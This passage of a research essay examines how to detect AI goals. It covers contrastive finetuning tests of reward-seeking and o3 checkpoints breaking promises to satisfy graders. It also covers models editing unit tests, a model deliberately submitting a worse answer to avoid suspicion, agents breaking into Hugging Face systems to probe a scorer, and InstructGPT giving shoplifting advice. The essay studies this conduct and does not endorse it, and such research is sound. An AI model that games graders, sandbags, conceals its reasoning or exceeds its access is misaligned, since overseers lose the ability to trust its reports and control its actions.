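At q = 1 this is the trained model, and at q = 0 it is the original. In one example, reducing q to 0.8 didn't make the planted bias less frequent. Lower values recovered more of the original's abilities but weakened the bias. They advise against mixing in chat data because it left a recognisable style in the models' reasoning in all six of their comparisons. Minder and colleagues had proposed mixing to reduce readable traces in activations, but they used general web text, and the medical models' activations showed almost no such traces to begin with.

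### What the objection leaves standing

A planted goal is arguably still a useful minimum test, because a method that can't find a goal with strong traces is unlikely to find one with fainter traces. Wang and colleagues' results weaken this argument, since a tool may fail on a planted model only because the training damaged the model. The argument is stronger when the same tool fails on several planted models trained in different ways. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model because nobody knows which kind best resembles a future model with a goal of its own.

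Another reply is that better tools can detect weaker traces. Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on models whose training data contained up to twice as much ordinary text as planted documents. It found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method at every ratio, and an agent using those tokens described the planted topic better. But the models in this test had learned false facts about cakes, which are easier to recognise from a few words than a goal such as pleasing reward models.

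Planted goals can also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers trained the Haiku model and its copy specifically to withstand questioning, whereas a model that picked up a goal by accident might reveal it in ordinary conversation. We don't know whether this outweighs the ways in which planted goals are easier to find, because testing that would require a natural goal that researchers had confirmed independently.

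Studies of planted models can also measure false alarms if they include harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models along with three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Auditing is harder when models conceal their behavior. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team examined two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests and three that did not. Kocher and colleagues report that the team classified only one of the five correctly.

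## Does the model follow the grader or its developers?

The chatbots in the previous section had a planted goal of pleasing reward models. A model might also acquire such a goal without anyone planting it. In reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores a language model's outputs, for example by running tests on its code or by having another model rate its answers. A model that learns what graders look for and aims for it will do well in almost any training task.

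*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026), calls this *reward-seeking*. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Earning a lot of reward is not enough. The boat that circled in Coast Runners was not reward-seeking, because it had no notion of a scoring process. The definition also covers graders outside training, such as the scorer of a safety test or a monitor that watches a deployed model.

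### Why new environments don't separate the two goals

Moving the coin in CoinRun exposed the agent's proxy because "go right" then earned nothing. A reward-seeker, meaning a model that does whatever the grader rewards, would go to the coin if the grader still rewarded reaching it. A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers want act alike wherever the grader is right and the reward-seeker predicts it correctly, so training on more such situations doesn't correct the reward-seeker.

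A reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers behave differently when the grader is wrong. In training, though, such cases reward the reward-seeker and push the model away from what the developers intended. The two also behave differently when no grader is present or its verdict no longer matters to the model, which is when developers most need the model to behave well and can least easily check that it does. A decorrelation test for this proxy therefore has to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

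### Stating the conflict in the prompt

The easiest way to test whether a model follows the grader or its developers is to write a conflict between them into the prompt. Højmark and colleagues gave models short Python exercises and added a note that, for example, the grader rewards double quotes while OpenAI's leadership prefers single quotes. They swapped the preferences and measured how much the code changed. The choice of quotes doesn't affect whether the code works, so a model that switches quotes when the preferences are swapped is probably trying to please whoever prefers the ones it uses.

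This test can detect a preference that the researchers supply. When they added an instruction to satisfy one party above all others, the models followed that party wherever in the prompt the note appeared. The researchers then removed the instruction and tested an early and a late training checkpoint of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Both favoured the grader, but neither consistently favoured it more than the other did. The early checkpoint favoured it more when the note was in the system or developer part of the prompt. When the note was in the user's message, the grader's advantage over users was 56 percentage points at the early checkpoint and 69 at the late one, while its advantage over leadership was 50 and 48.

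One likely reason is that a model can recognise the stated conflict as a test. In one transcript, the late checkpoint reasoned that the grader would decide whether it passed, but that the exercise might be checking whether it would side with OpenAI even if that lowered its grade. It then wrote the code that leadership wanted. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model with safety training, could switch sides when the researchers added one line before the task, the tag "subtle_bug", which tends to make models think about a task's purpose. Its gaps in favour of the grader went from +19 and +40 points to −9 and −5.

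The o3 checkpoints rarely defected this openly. More often, the model reasoned at length about what the test might be for, and the researchers couldn't tell which thought had led to its answer. The late checkpoint also followed ordinary instructions less reliably on a benchmark unrelated to graders, which would shrink its gaps regardless of its goal.

A model that sides with its developers because it expects the people running the test to approve is still reward-seeking, although it would be classified as loyal. Højmark and colleagues conclude that stating the conflict can detect reward-seeking but can't measure how much of it a model has. Their argument relies partly on the expectation that more reinforcement learning makes models more reward-seeking, but the prompt test did not show such an increase. They acknowledge that the flat signals could mean either that the tendency is growing and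 the tests miss it, or that it isn't growing. A different method therefore needs more support than agreement with that expectation.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Their method is *contrastive synthetic document finetuning*. Finetuning means training an existing model further, here on invented documents written as if certain claims were true. Marks and colleagues used such documents to teach their model about the 52 biases. Højmark and colleagues use them to put a belief about the grader into the model before the test, so that the prompt need not state any conflict. The procedure is as follows:

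1. Choose a coding style, the grader, and a rival authority whose preference will be the opposite of the grader's.
2. Write a description of a fictional world for each authority. A language model extracts facts from it and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts.
3. Finetune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers the style and the rival prefers its opposite. Finetune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
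4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each uses the style.

The researchers used three style choices: list comprehensions or explicit loops, double or single quotes, and code that catches errors or stops at the first one. The rival authorities were the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that served as a control because it has no natural place in a coding model's situation. The documents describe only what each authority prefers. If they had also described AI models following those preferences, the copies could simply have imitated those models.

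The documents include a rival authority because early experiments with documents about a single authority failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Its goal hadn't changed, only its belief about what that goal required. Similarly, a model that wants to please users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes users want it too. Documents in which users prefer the opposite style prevent that inference.

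Write G for the grader, D for the rival, f for the style and ¬f for its opposite. R(G_f, D_¬f) is the rate of style f in the copy that believes the grader prefers f and the rival prefers ¬f. The measured gap is

Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Using log odds keeps gaps comparable when one style is already very common or very rare. The researchers smooth the rates so that 0% and 100% don't produce infinite values.

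As a simple model, suppose the log-odds of using the style are b by default, the belief about the grader shifts them by g towards whatever the grader prefers, and the belief about the rival shifts them by d towards whatever the rival prefers. The first copy then has log-odds of b + g − d and the second b − g + d, so the gap is 2(g − d). Because b cancels, the gap measures how much more the grader's preference affects the model than the rival's does. It can grow because g is larger or because d is smaller, and comparisons between two rivals help to tell which.

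### Models with known targets

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of the model in the grid-world study: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they first instructed the model to favour the chosen authority in tasks where the three disagreed, and kept the runs in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs to present this preference as the model's own aim, and trained a fresh copy on the edited runs. When asked directly what they optimised for, the three models named their intended target on 99%, 82% and 94% of questions respectively.

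On the short Python exercises, the method identified the right target for all three models. The grader-pleasing model used list comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when it believed that the grader wanted them and users didn't than when it believed the reverse. The results were also mostly right on three other sets of coding tasks, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on each set.

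The researchers attribute this result to the model rather than the method, because the original GPT-OSS-120B already leaned towards the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its target least well. Its training did move the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks. These are good reasons, but an auditor who didn't know the target would have concluded that this model slightly preferred the grader. The method seems more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for determining which authority one model follows.

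The finetuning also weakened the preference it was meant to measure. Before being finetuned on the documents, the three models acted for their intended authority in about 70% of a separate set of conflicts. Afterwards they did so in between 37% and 46%, although they still clearly favoured that authority over any other.

As with other planted goals, success here may not carry over to goals that arise in ordinary training. Højmark and colleagues say their relatively small amount of training probably taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

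### The o3 checkpoints

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 finetuned copies, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets placed the coding inside a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

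Averaged over the 14 sets, the grader's advantage over each rival grew from the early to the late checkpoint, while the gaps between rivals changed little. The table gives the researchers' estimated probability that each gap grew. A value near 0.5 means the data don't favour growth or shrinkage.

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
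| Short Python exercises | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For the averages of the three pairs without the grader, the probabilities were 0.623 (users against leadership), 0.980 (users against EU law) and 0.835 (leadership against EU law). The gap between users and EU law probably grew too, but much less than the grader's gaps. The advantage of users and leadership over EU law didn't shrink, as it should have if the late checkpoint had merely stopped favoring them. The growth in the grader's gaps therefore seems to come mainly from the grader.

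The probabilities of 1.000 are less conclusive than they look because they account for chance in the models' answers but not for differences between finetuning runs, and each rate comes from a single run. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates were between 82% and 86%. That consistency is reassuring, but any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents. All four checkpoints also come from one training run of one model.

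#### Keeping a promise or finishing the task

A preference for single quotes is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment using honesty instead. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished.

In the test, the model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, and can get them only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then keep the promise and leave the task unfinished, or break it and finish.

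| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the log-odds scale, the gap is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. In a transcript that the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that a grader running unit tests would fail an honest refusal, made the promise, and broke it without telling the user.

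The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke the promise before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing didn't make the model less honest. In the other condition, the model became honest even though leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Both results fit a model that follows the grader, and the second shows that such a model can look very well behaved when it expects honesty to score well.

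At the early checkpoint, the rate fell well below its starting level in both conditions. The researchers suspect that documents that often discussed promises and honesty made both copies more honest in general. Comparing the copies reduces the influence of this side effect, but it may not be equal in both. The documents also described situations much like the test, in which a constraint blocks a task. In a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

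### Caring about the grader or remembering it

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late checkpoint had changed in some way other than becoming more reward-seeking. The trend remained when they compared answers with similar lengths of reasoning, and when they used plain differences in rates instead of log-odds. All four checkpoints also answered direct questions about the grader's preference almost perfectly, so the late one had not simply learned the documents better.

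Among the longest-reasoning answers to the ten moral-conflict sets, the share in which the model mentioned the documents' claims while working rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. To account for this, the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled an authority's preference and misattributed none. The grader's gaps still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 on average. But the filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers in any of these ten sets, and none in several.

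The filter also doesn't require the model to recall both preferences. Across the four original sets of tasks, the checkpoints' reasoning mentioned almost only the grader's preference and hardly ever what users or leadership wanted or what EU law required. Most of the retained answers therefore probably come from a model that recalled only the grader's preference. A model might follow the grader because it weighs both preferences and favours the grader's, or because training on coding exercises has made graders the first thing it thinks of when it writes code. Both count as reward-seeking under Højmark and colleagues' definition, but a reminder of what users want might change the model's behaviour only in the second case.

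The model may instead have learned the goal of writing good code and treat the grader as an expert on it. One of the documents describes the grader's preferred style as a strong signal of Python expertise. The researchers suggested testing this with a grader whose preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, but had not run the test. This explanation fits the honesty experiment less well, since breaking a promise doesn't improve the code.

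### After training on tasks that a model can cheat

If the method measures reward-seeking, models that have learned to cheat for reward should score higher on it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two such models, made from GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5. Their training rewarded code that passed unit tests, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each with the model it was made from, using the same documents for both.

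On the short Python exercises, the average gap favouring the grader's preference between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The larger increase for GPT-OSS is expected, since Redwood had separately noticed that it picked up cheating faster and reasoned about it more openly. Gaps were generally larger for the cheating models on the other tasks too, except on the promise task, where Kimi's were smaller or negative and the estimates were very uncertain.

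The documents never mention editing tests, and the researchers infer that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, not just a set of tricks. A separate project supports a narrower reading. Its researchers trained the same two base models with reinforcement learning alone, without documents that revealed how to cheat, and may have produced the models that Højmark and colleagues tested. The trained models cheated more than the originals in new environments, but the increase was uneven. In one environment, the reward function was in a file that the model could have found and exploited. The model usually didn't look, but on the few occasions when it did, it found and exploited the function. In a number-guessing task, the models took the best-rewarded action once they had come across it, but they rarely explored.

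The researchers argue that a general drive for reward would have produced fairly even gains wherever the models could game a score. Their best guess is that training taught the models a varied set of tricks and a slight tendency to use them. They also ran six tests of broader misconduct, such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, and found that training had added almost none.

These results are more consistent with the 86-point gap than they first appear. Højmark and colleagues give the model its belief about the grader, so it doesn't have to find out what earns reward, and then test it on coding tasks, which resemble its training. The gap shows that GPT-OSS-120B readily acts on such a belief in code, but it gives little evidence about whether the model would try to find out what the grader rewards in an unfamiliar setting. The RL-only result is also limited, since nearly all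 its training tasks involved software and its researchers allow that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more consistent reward-seeker.

In one experiment, they added an instruction partway through training that told the models never to cheat, while the reward still favoured cheating. Reward and cheating fell briefly and then rose again, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the instruction. At least in this setting, reinforcement learning taught the models to override a developer's explicit wish, without making them noticeably worse elsewhere.

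### Statements, actions and activations

The contrastive method takes a lot of work, because every comparison requires two newly finetuned models. Højmark and colleagues also review three kinds of more direct evidence: what a model writes in its reasoning, what it does, and what researchers can read from its activations.

A model's stated reasoning is the easiest evidence to read. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. During training, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model hid that it had access to a correct answer. According to Højmark and colleagues, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious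 if anyone checks".

A model's actions can reveal a concern with the grader that its reasoning leaves out. On the same tests, the o3 checkpoints targeted the grader in their final actions in 39% to 42% of transcripts, more often than they wrote about it. When they could run commands, they searched for or read grading scripts in up to a third of samples. An action alone can be ambiguous, though, because a model that opens a grading file may have come across it while exploring its workspace. The researchers counted such cases too.

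These kinds of evidence disagree about whether reward-seeking grew during o3's training:

| Evidence | Change from the early to the late checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Gap after finetuning on documents | Grew on average |
| Gap when the prompt states the conflict | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning that states an aim to satisfy a grader | Roughly flat, but lower on the stated-conflict tasks |
| Actions that target the grader | Roughly flat, but lower on the stated-conflict tasks |
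| Searches for grading files on reward-seeking tests | Grew |
| Reasoning about tests and oversight in general | Grew |

Højmark and colleagues' explanation is that the late checkpoint reasons more about being tested, which distorts its stated aims and actions when the prompt makes the conflict plain. The documents avoid this by leaving the conflict out of the prompt. The explanation is plausible, and the growing number of searches supports it. But another model labeled the stated aims and actions, and the researchers call those labels noisy, so the flat rows could hide a real change in either direction.

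Activations can reveal a model's awareness of the grader when its words and actions do not. For Claude Opus 4.8, Højmark and colleagues cite an activation monitor that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. A critic makes the general objection in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down.

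Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 nevertheless describes the model's stated reasoning as a good reflection of its later behaviour. It adds that the tendency to reason about grading seemed to affect behaviour only modestly, but was a trend worth watching. These findings are compatible if the model can be aware of a grader without acting on it.

Steering gives evidence about whether a model acts on its awareness of the grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that this awareness increased during training and that the model did not always state it. Steering against the awareness changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments. Højmark and colleagues report that it also lowered the training reward. Disturbing the network could lower reward by itself, so the change in communication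 is more informative.

That change seems narrow. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the card, reports hidden grader awareness in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating was a high risk, and active exploitation in 6%. According to the summary, the awareness affected presentation, such as hedging and displays of openness, but not the code itself. The 24% isn't comparable with the 5% for Opus 4.8, which covers a broader sample of episodes from a different model. Anthropic also found less grader awareness in deployment than in training.

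The activation evidence therefore supports the claims that models represent graders and that this can influence how they present their work. It is weaker evidence that they would side with a grader against their developers, because neither the monitors nor the steering put the two in conflict. The contrastive method does, but it can't show where in the network the preference lies. A next step would be to steer against the grader representation in the two finetuned copies and see whether this closes the gap between them.

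### Remaining weaknesses of the method

Finetuning on documents produces a new model, but the conclusions are about the original one. Højmark and colleagues didn't broadly compare the two on unrelated prompts, so the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Comparing checkpoints finetuned on the same documents reduces this problem only if the documents affect each checkpoint in the same way.

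A small gap on a new model is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model does little reward-seeking or that the researchers' recipe doesn't suit it. They had to adjust the recipe many times before the beliefs reliably affected behaviour, since models often answered questions about the documents correctly but ignored them while coding.

Models may eventually recognise the implanted beliefs as fake, which would give this method the same problem as the prompt test. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs of doubt. Weaker models flagged suspicious answers, a stronger model rechecked them, and the researchers read those that remained. They found one clear case, in which a cheating model wondered whether its information about the grader was a red herring. The search covered only stated doubt and left out the ten moral-conflict sets. Activation monitors might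 catch unstated doubt, but they would need examples of it to train on.

The results also apply only to the kinds of task tested, which were mostly short and involved code. A model may attend to graders when its task looks like a training exercise but not in ordinary conversation. Anthropic's finding that its own model showed less awareness in deployment is consistent with this. If so, attention to graders would be less of a concern in most conversations than in long coding projects, where a deployed model's work looks much like its training. The researchers also tested only a few authorities, so a model could give more weight to one they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour.

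Finally, the gap doesn't show why a model follows the grader. It may want approval for its own sake, or it may want something else and please graders so that nobody retrains it. As long as the grader has power over the model, both motives lead to the same choice. A further pair of beliefs could separate them, in which the grader still scores the work but nobody will use the scores to change the model. A model that wants high scores for their own sake would keep following the grader, while one that pleases graders only to avoid retraining would have no reason to. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both motives.

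## Does knowing the agent's goal settle the label? InstructGPT's harmful answers

Researchers who know exactly what goal a model pursues may still be unable to say whether its failure is specification gaming or goal misgeneralization, because that also depends on how the training reward would have scored the behaviour. Shah and colleagues ran into this problem with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human preferences.

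When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 only produced similar questions. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical advice, although OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Shah and colleagues guess that its training included few harmful questions. On innocuous questions, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" call for the same response, so the model could have learned either goal. On this reading, the advice is goal misgeneralization, and Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as being informative even when that is harmful.

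OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives a reason for doubt. When the criteria conflicted during training, OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations it asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Labellers who followed the training priorities may well have preferred the harmful advice to a refusal. If so, the model did what its reward favoured, which is specification gaming.

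Perhaps neither label fits. OpenAI's researchers write that they let the model produce harmful output if the user requested it, and left refusals to later work. Shah and colleagues describe specification gaming as the result of a flaw the designers did not foresee, but OpenAI foresaw this one. As with the yellow gem, how to classify the behaviour depends partly on what the designers wanted at the time.

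### Would the labellers have preferred a refusal?

One of InstructGPT's developers told Shah and colleagues that the rewards for informative answers to harmful questions were probably quite noisy, because some labellers would have preferred such answers and others would not. This was a guess, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the case was still unclear.

They suggest settling the label by asking how the labellers would have reacted if the model had politely declined to answer. If the labellers would have preferred the refusal, the advice is goal misgeneralization; otherwise, it is specification gaming.

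The training method shows how fine this line can be. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. OpenAI then trained a reward model so that the difference between the scores of two responses represented the log-odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other. If p is the share of labellers who would prefer the shoplifting advice to a refusal, a perfectly trained reward model would give

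score(advice) − score(refusal) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The advice scores 0.41 higher than the refusal when p is 60%, and 0.41 lower when p is 40%. The model could behave the same way in both cases, but the label changes when p crosses 50%.

Finding p from the training data would be difficult. Estimating it to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 independent judgements of the same comparison, but most comparisons in the data have only one contractor's label. Labellers also ranked only the responses they saw, so if none of these was a refusal, the data contain no comparison with one. OpenAI could ask labellers now, but their answer would depend on whether it gave them the priorities from training or those from the final evaluation. The training priorities are the relevant ones because the counterfactual concerns the training reward.

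During reinforcement learning, InstructGPT's rewards came from a reward model rather than directly from the labellers, and this model predicted the preferences of the labellers it had learned from with only about 72% accuracy. Suppose that most labellers would have preferred a refusal, but the reward model had seen few harmful questions and scored the advice highly because it was detailed. InstructGPT would then have gamed the reward model, and the reward model would have misgeneralized from the labellers' judgements. Whether the chatbot's failure counts as gaming or misgeneralization therefore depends on whether we treat the reward model or the labellers as its grader.

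If OpenAI kept the reward model, it can at least compare the scores that model gives to the advice and to a refusal. But a small difference might not explain the behaviour. The reinforcement learning also penalised the model for drifting from an earlier version trained to imitate labellers' demonstrations, so the habit of answering may have come from that version.

Shah and colleagues expect such calls to become harder as systems grow more complicated, because developers will find it harder to analyse the labels or rewards they actually gave and to work out those they would have given.

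### Three facts and two identical mice

Choosing the label requires knowing three things: what the system pursues, what reward its behaviour would have earned in training, and whether the situation differs from those in training. Decorrelation tests and interpretability provide evidence only about the first.

A thought experiment shows why they can't supply the rest. Two laboratories each train a mouse in the same mazes, with the cheese always on the top right square. The first gives 10 points for reaching the cheese. The second gives 10 points for reaching the top right square, because its designers thought the two goals were equivalent. Every action earns the same reward in both laboratories, so if they also use the same starting parameters and random numbers, the two networks end up identical.

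Both laboratories then move the cheese, and both mice run past it to the corner. The first mouse earns nothing, so its behaviour is goal misgeneralization, while the second earns 10 points, so its behaviour is specification gaming. No probe or edit could reveal the difference, because the networks are the same, and so are the records of rewards in training. Only the reward rule, applied to the new maze, separates the two cases. Langosco and colleagues note that misspecified rewards can produce similar failures if the designer specifies a proxy that works in training but not elsewhere, which is the second laboratory's mistake.

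A rule written as a line of code is easy to apply to a new situation, and a rule written in words can be too. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the language model Gopher was given ten example dialogues in which it asked the user for the unknown values in sums such as "j + o − 6" and then evaluated them. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When a sum had none, such as "6 + 2", Gopher often asked a needless question like "What's 6?". Its instructions were to give the value once all variables were known, so the question clearly broke them.

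When people provide the reward, the rule for what earns it may not cover cases they never judged. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that learns to write code changes from programmers' comparisons, and whose learned goal is to have humans click "merge". At first it does this by writing useful code, but later it hacks into financial systems and bribes people to click. They call the goal misgeneralized. That label fits if the reward is for what an honest programmer would approve. If the reward is for whatever a human approves, a bribed approval counts, and the system is gaming its specification instead. The training data fits both readings, because nobody took bribes during training.

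Whether a situation differs from training also depends partly on what we count as training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a grid world where it never stopped learning and where trees grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward, and it became so good at chopping that it usually cut down the whole forest. It then got almost no reward for a long period before it learned to chop sustainably. The experiment had no separate test phase. Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent had experienced up to a given moment as training and whatever came next as new, so they count the deforestation as goal misgeneralization. An observer who counted the whole run as training would call it a mistake the agent made while learning.

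### One disposition, two labels

A reward-seeking model can fall under either label without any change in what it has learned. For example, a model might write whatever code it expects its grader to accept. If automated tests were the only grader in training, the model may write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. This is specification gaming because the code scores well.

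Now suppose that experts read every line during training and rejected such tricks, but after deployment the code only has to pass automated tests. The model again writes code just to pass the tests. This is goal misgeneralization, because the experts would have given that code a low score and the situation didn't come up in training. In both cases the model aims to satisfy whoever or whatever is judging it. The cases differ in how well the training grader matched the developers' intent.

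The o3 experiments showed that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. That is a fact about the model's disposition, and it doesn't settle the label for the broken promises. To settle the label, OpenAI would have to run the graders from o3's training on those transcripts. A grader that checked only whether the task was finished would approve them, while one that also checked for honesty would not.

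Højmark and colleagues point out that when a reward-seeker acts without supervision, the approval it was tracking is undefined. A developer could still apply a training grader to a record of the model's actions. But if the model learned from several graders that disagree about the case, the label depends on which one the developer picks.

### A motive inferred from an incident

A system's goal can also be hard to establish when the evidence comes from an incident rather than an experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,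 judge that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

The judgement is based on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts that include their written reasoning. Part of the evidence is that answers alone would have been of little use to the agents, who had already worked out how to produce the string that counted as correct. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer they had not obtained in the intended way. In fact, OpenAI ran no such check, and the string alone would have passed. The agents' interest in the scorer therefore makes sense only given their mistaken belief about it.

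Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. They had six days on site and delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, although about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal model. The investigators could not question that model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

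They also found that agents joined the attack partly because they believed it would help the group find a way to cheat, and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. According to one researcher, the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent that mainly wanted to help would have written much the same messages about the scorer, because the others were asking about it.

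The contrastive method could help to separate these motives. Researchers would give copies of a model different beliefs about the scorer, then put them in a sealed simulation of the test in which the intended solution is impossible but the agent already has the correct string. They would also run one of the copies without any messages from other agents. The candidate motives predict different behaviour:

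| Main motive | Believes the scorer checks only the answer | Believes the scorer also checks the method | Same belief about the method, but no other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the correct answer | Submits it | Submits it | Submits it |
| Pass the test | Submits the answer | Investigates the scorer | Investigates the scorer |
| Help other agents | Does what they ask | Does what they ask | Has no particular reason to investigate |
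| Learn about scorers for its own sake | Investigates the scorer | Investigates the scorer | Investigates the scorer |

Two of the test's conditions include requests from other agents. Those requests would have to concern the scorer in both conditions, or the test could not distinguish a helpful agent from one that wants to pass. The test would also have to use GPT-5.6 Sol or a later model unless OpenAI restored the internal model, and a result for one model might not hold for the other.

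Even if we confirmed the motive, we would not know whether the attack was specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it provides little evidence about which rewards the models had received for similar behaviour.

### Can both labels apply?

Several works accept that specification gaming and goal misgeneralization can occur together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one, meaning that several goals fit the training data equally well. It gives an example that combines them, an experiment in which Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models in environments that allowed minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally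 went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function.

The flattery was gaming, because the training rewarded it. The tampering went beyond anything in the earlier environments, so it also involved generalization. Its score depends on which version of the reward function we use, since the original might give it nothing while the altered one gives it the maximum score. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

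A similar difficulty arises within specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the agent exploits bugs or missing constraints in the environment. Developers would change the reward in the first case and the environment in the second. The paper calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the constraints together specify the task.

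One way to reduce the overlap is to classify a failure by its cause. *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes asking whether the failure came mainly from incorrect training rewards or from the system's inductive biases. It suggests ignoring what the reward function would have returned in the new situation, because the system is not trained there and that hypothetical reward cannot have influenced its behaviour.

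This rule changes how we classify the two mice. Neither received an incorrect reward in training, so both failures come from inductive biases, and the difference between the two laboratories' reward rules does not matter. For InstructGPT, the question becomes whether labellers actually rewarded harmful answers, which is at least a question about what happened in training. The rule's weakness is the word "primarily". If labellers preferred the harmful answer in a few dozen comparisons and the rest involved innocuous questions, both causes contributed, and nobody has a rule for how many bad comparisons make the rewards the primary cause.

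### Keeping the labels or dropping them

The best reason to keep the labels apart is that the problems they describe need different remedies. Developers can correct a flawed reward, but that doesn't help when the reward is already correct and fits several goals. For that case, Shah and colleagues suggest training on more varied situations, or training a set of models that all fit the data and deferring to a human where the models disagree. They advise developers to make sure the scoring function is good first.

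The first laboratory only has to move the cheese, but for the second, the order of the changes matters. If the second laboratory moves the cheese around in training but keeps rewarding the mouse for reaching the corner, it will teach the mouse to ignore cheese. If it corrects the reward rule but leaves the cheese in the corner, the training will not change.

The second laboratory's failure counts as specification gaming, but correcting the reward is only half of its remedy. Deferring to humans when trained agents disagree would also work, and equally well for both laboratories, because their training data are the same. A set of mice that fits those data could include corner-seekers and cheese-seekers, which would disagree as soon as the cheese moved. Deferring would not help with the boat in Coast Runners, because circling earned more than finishing the race during training, so every boat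 that had learned well would circle. This remedy depends on whether the training rewards were wrong, not on what the reward rule would return in the new situation.

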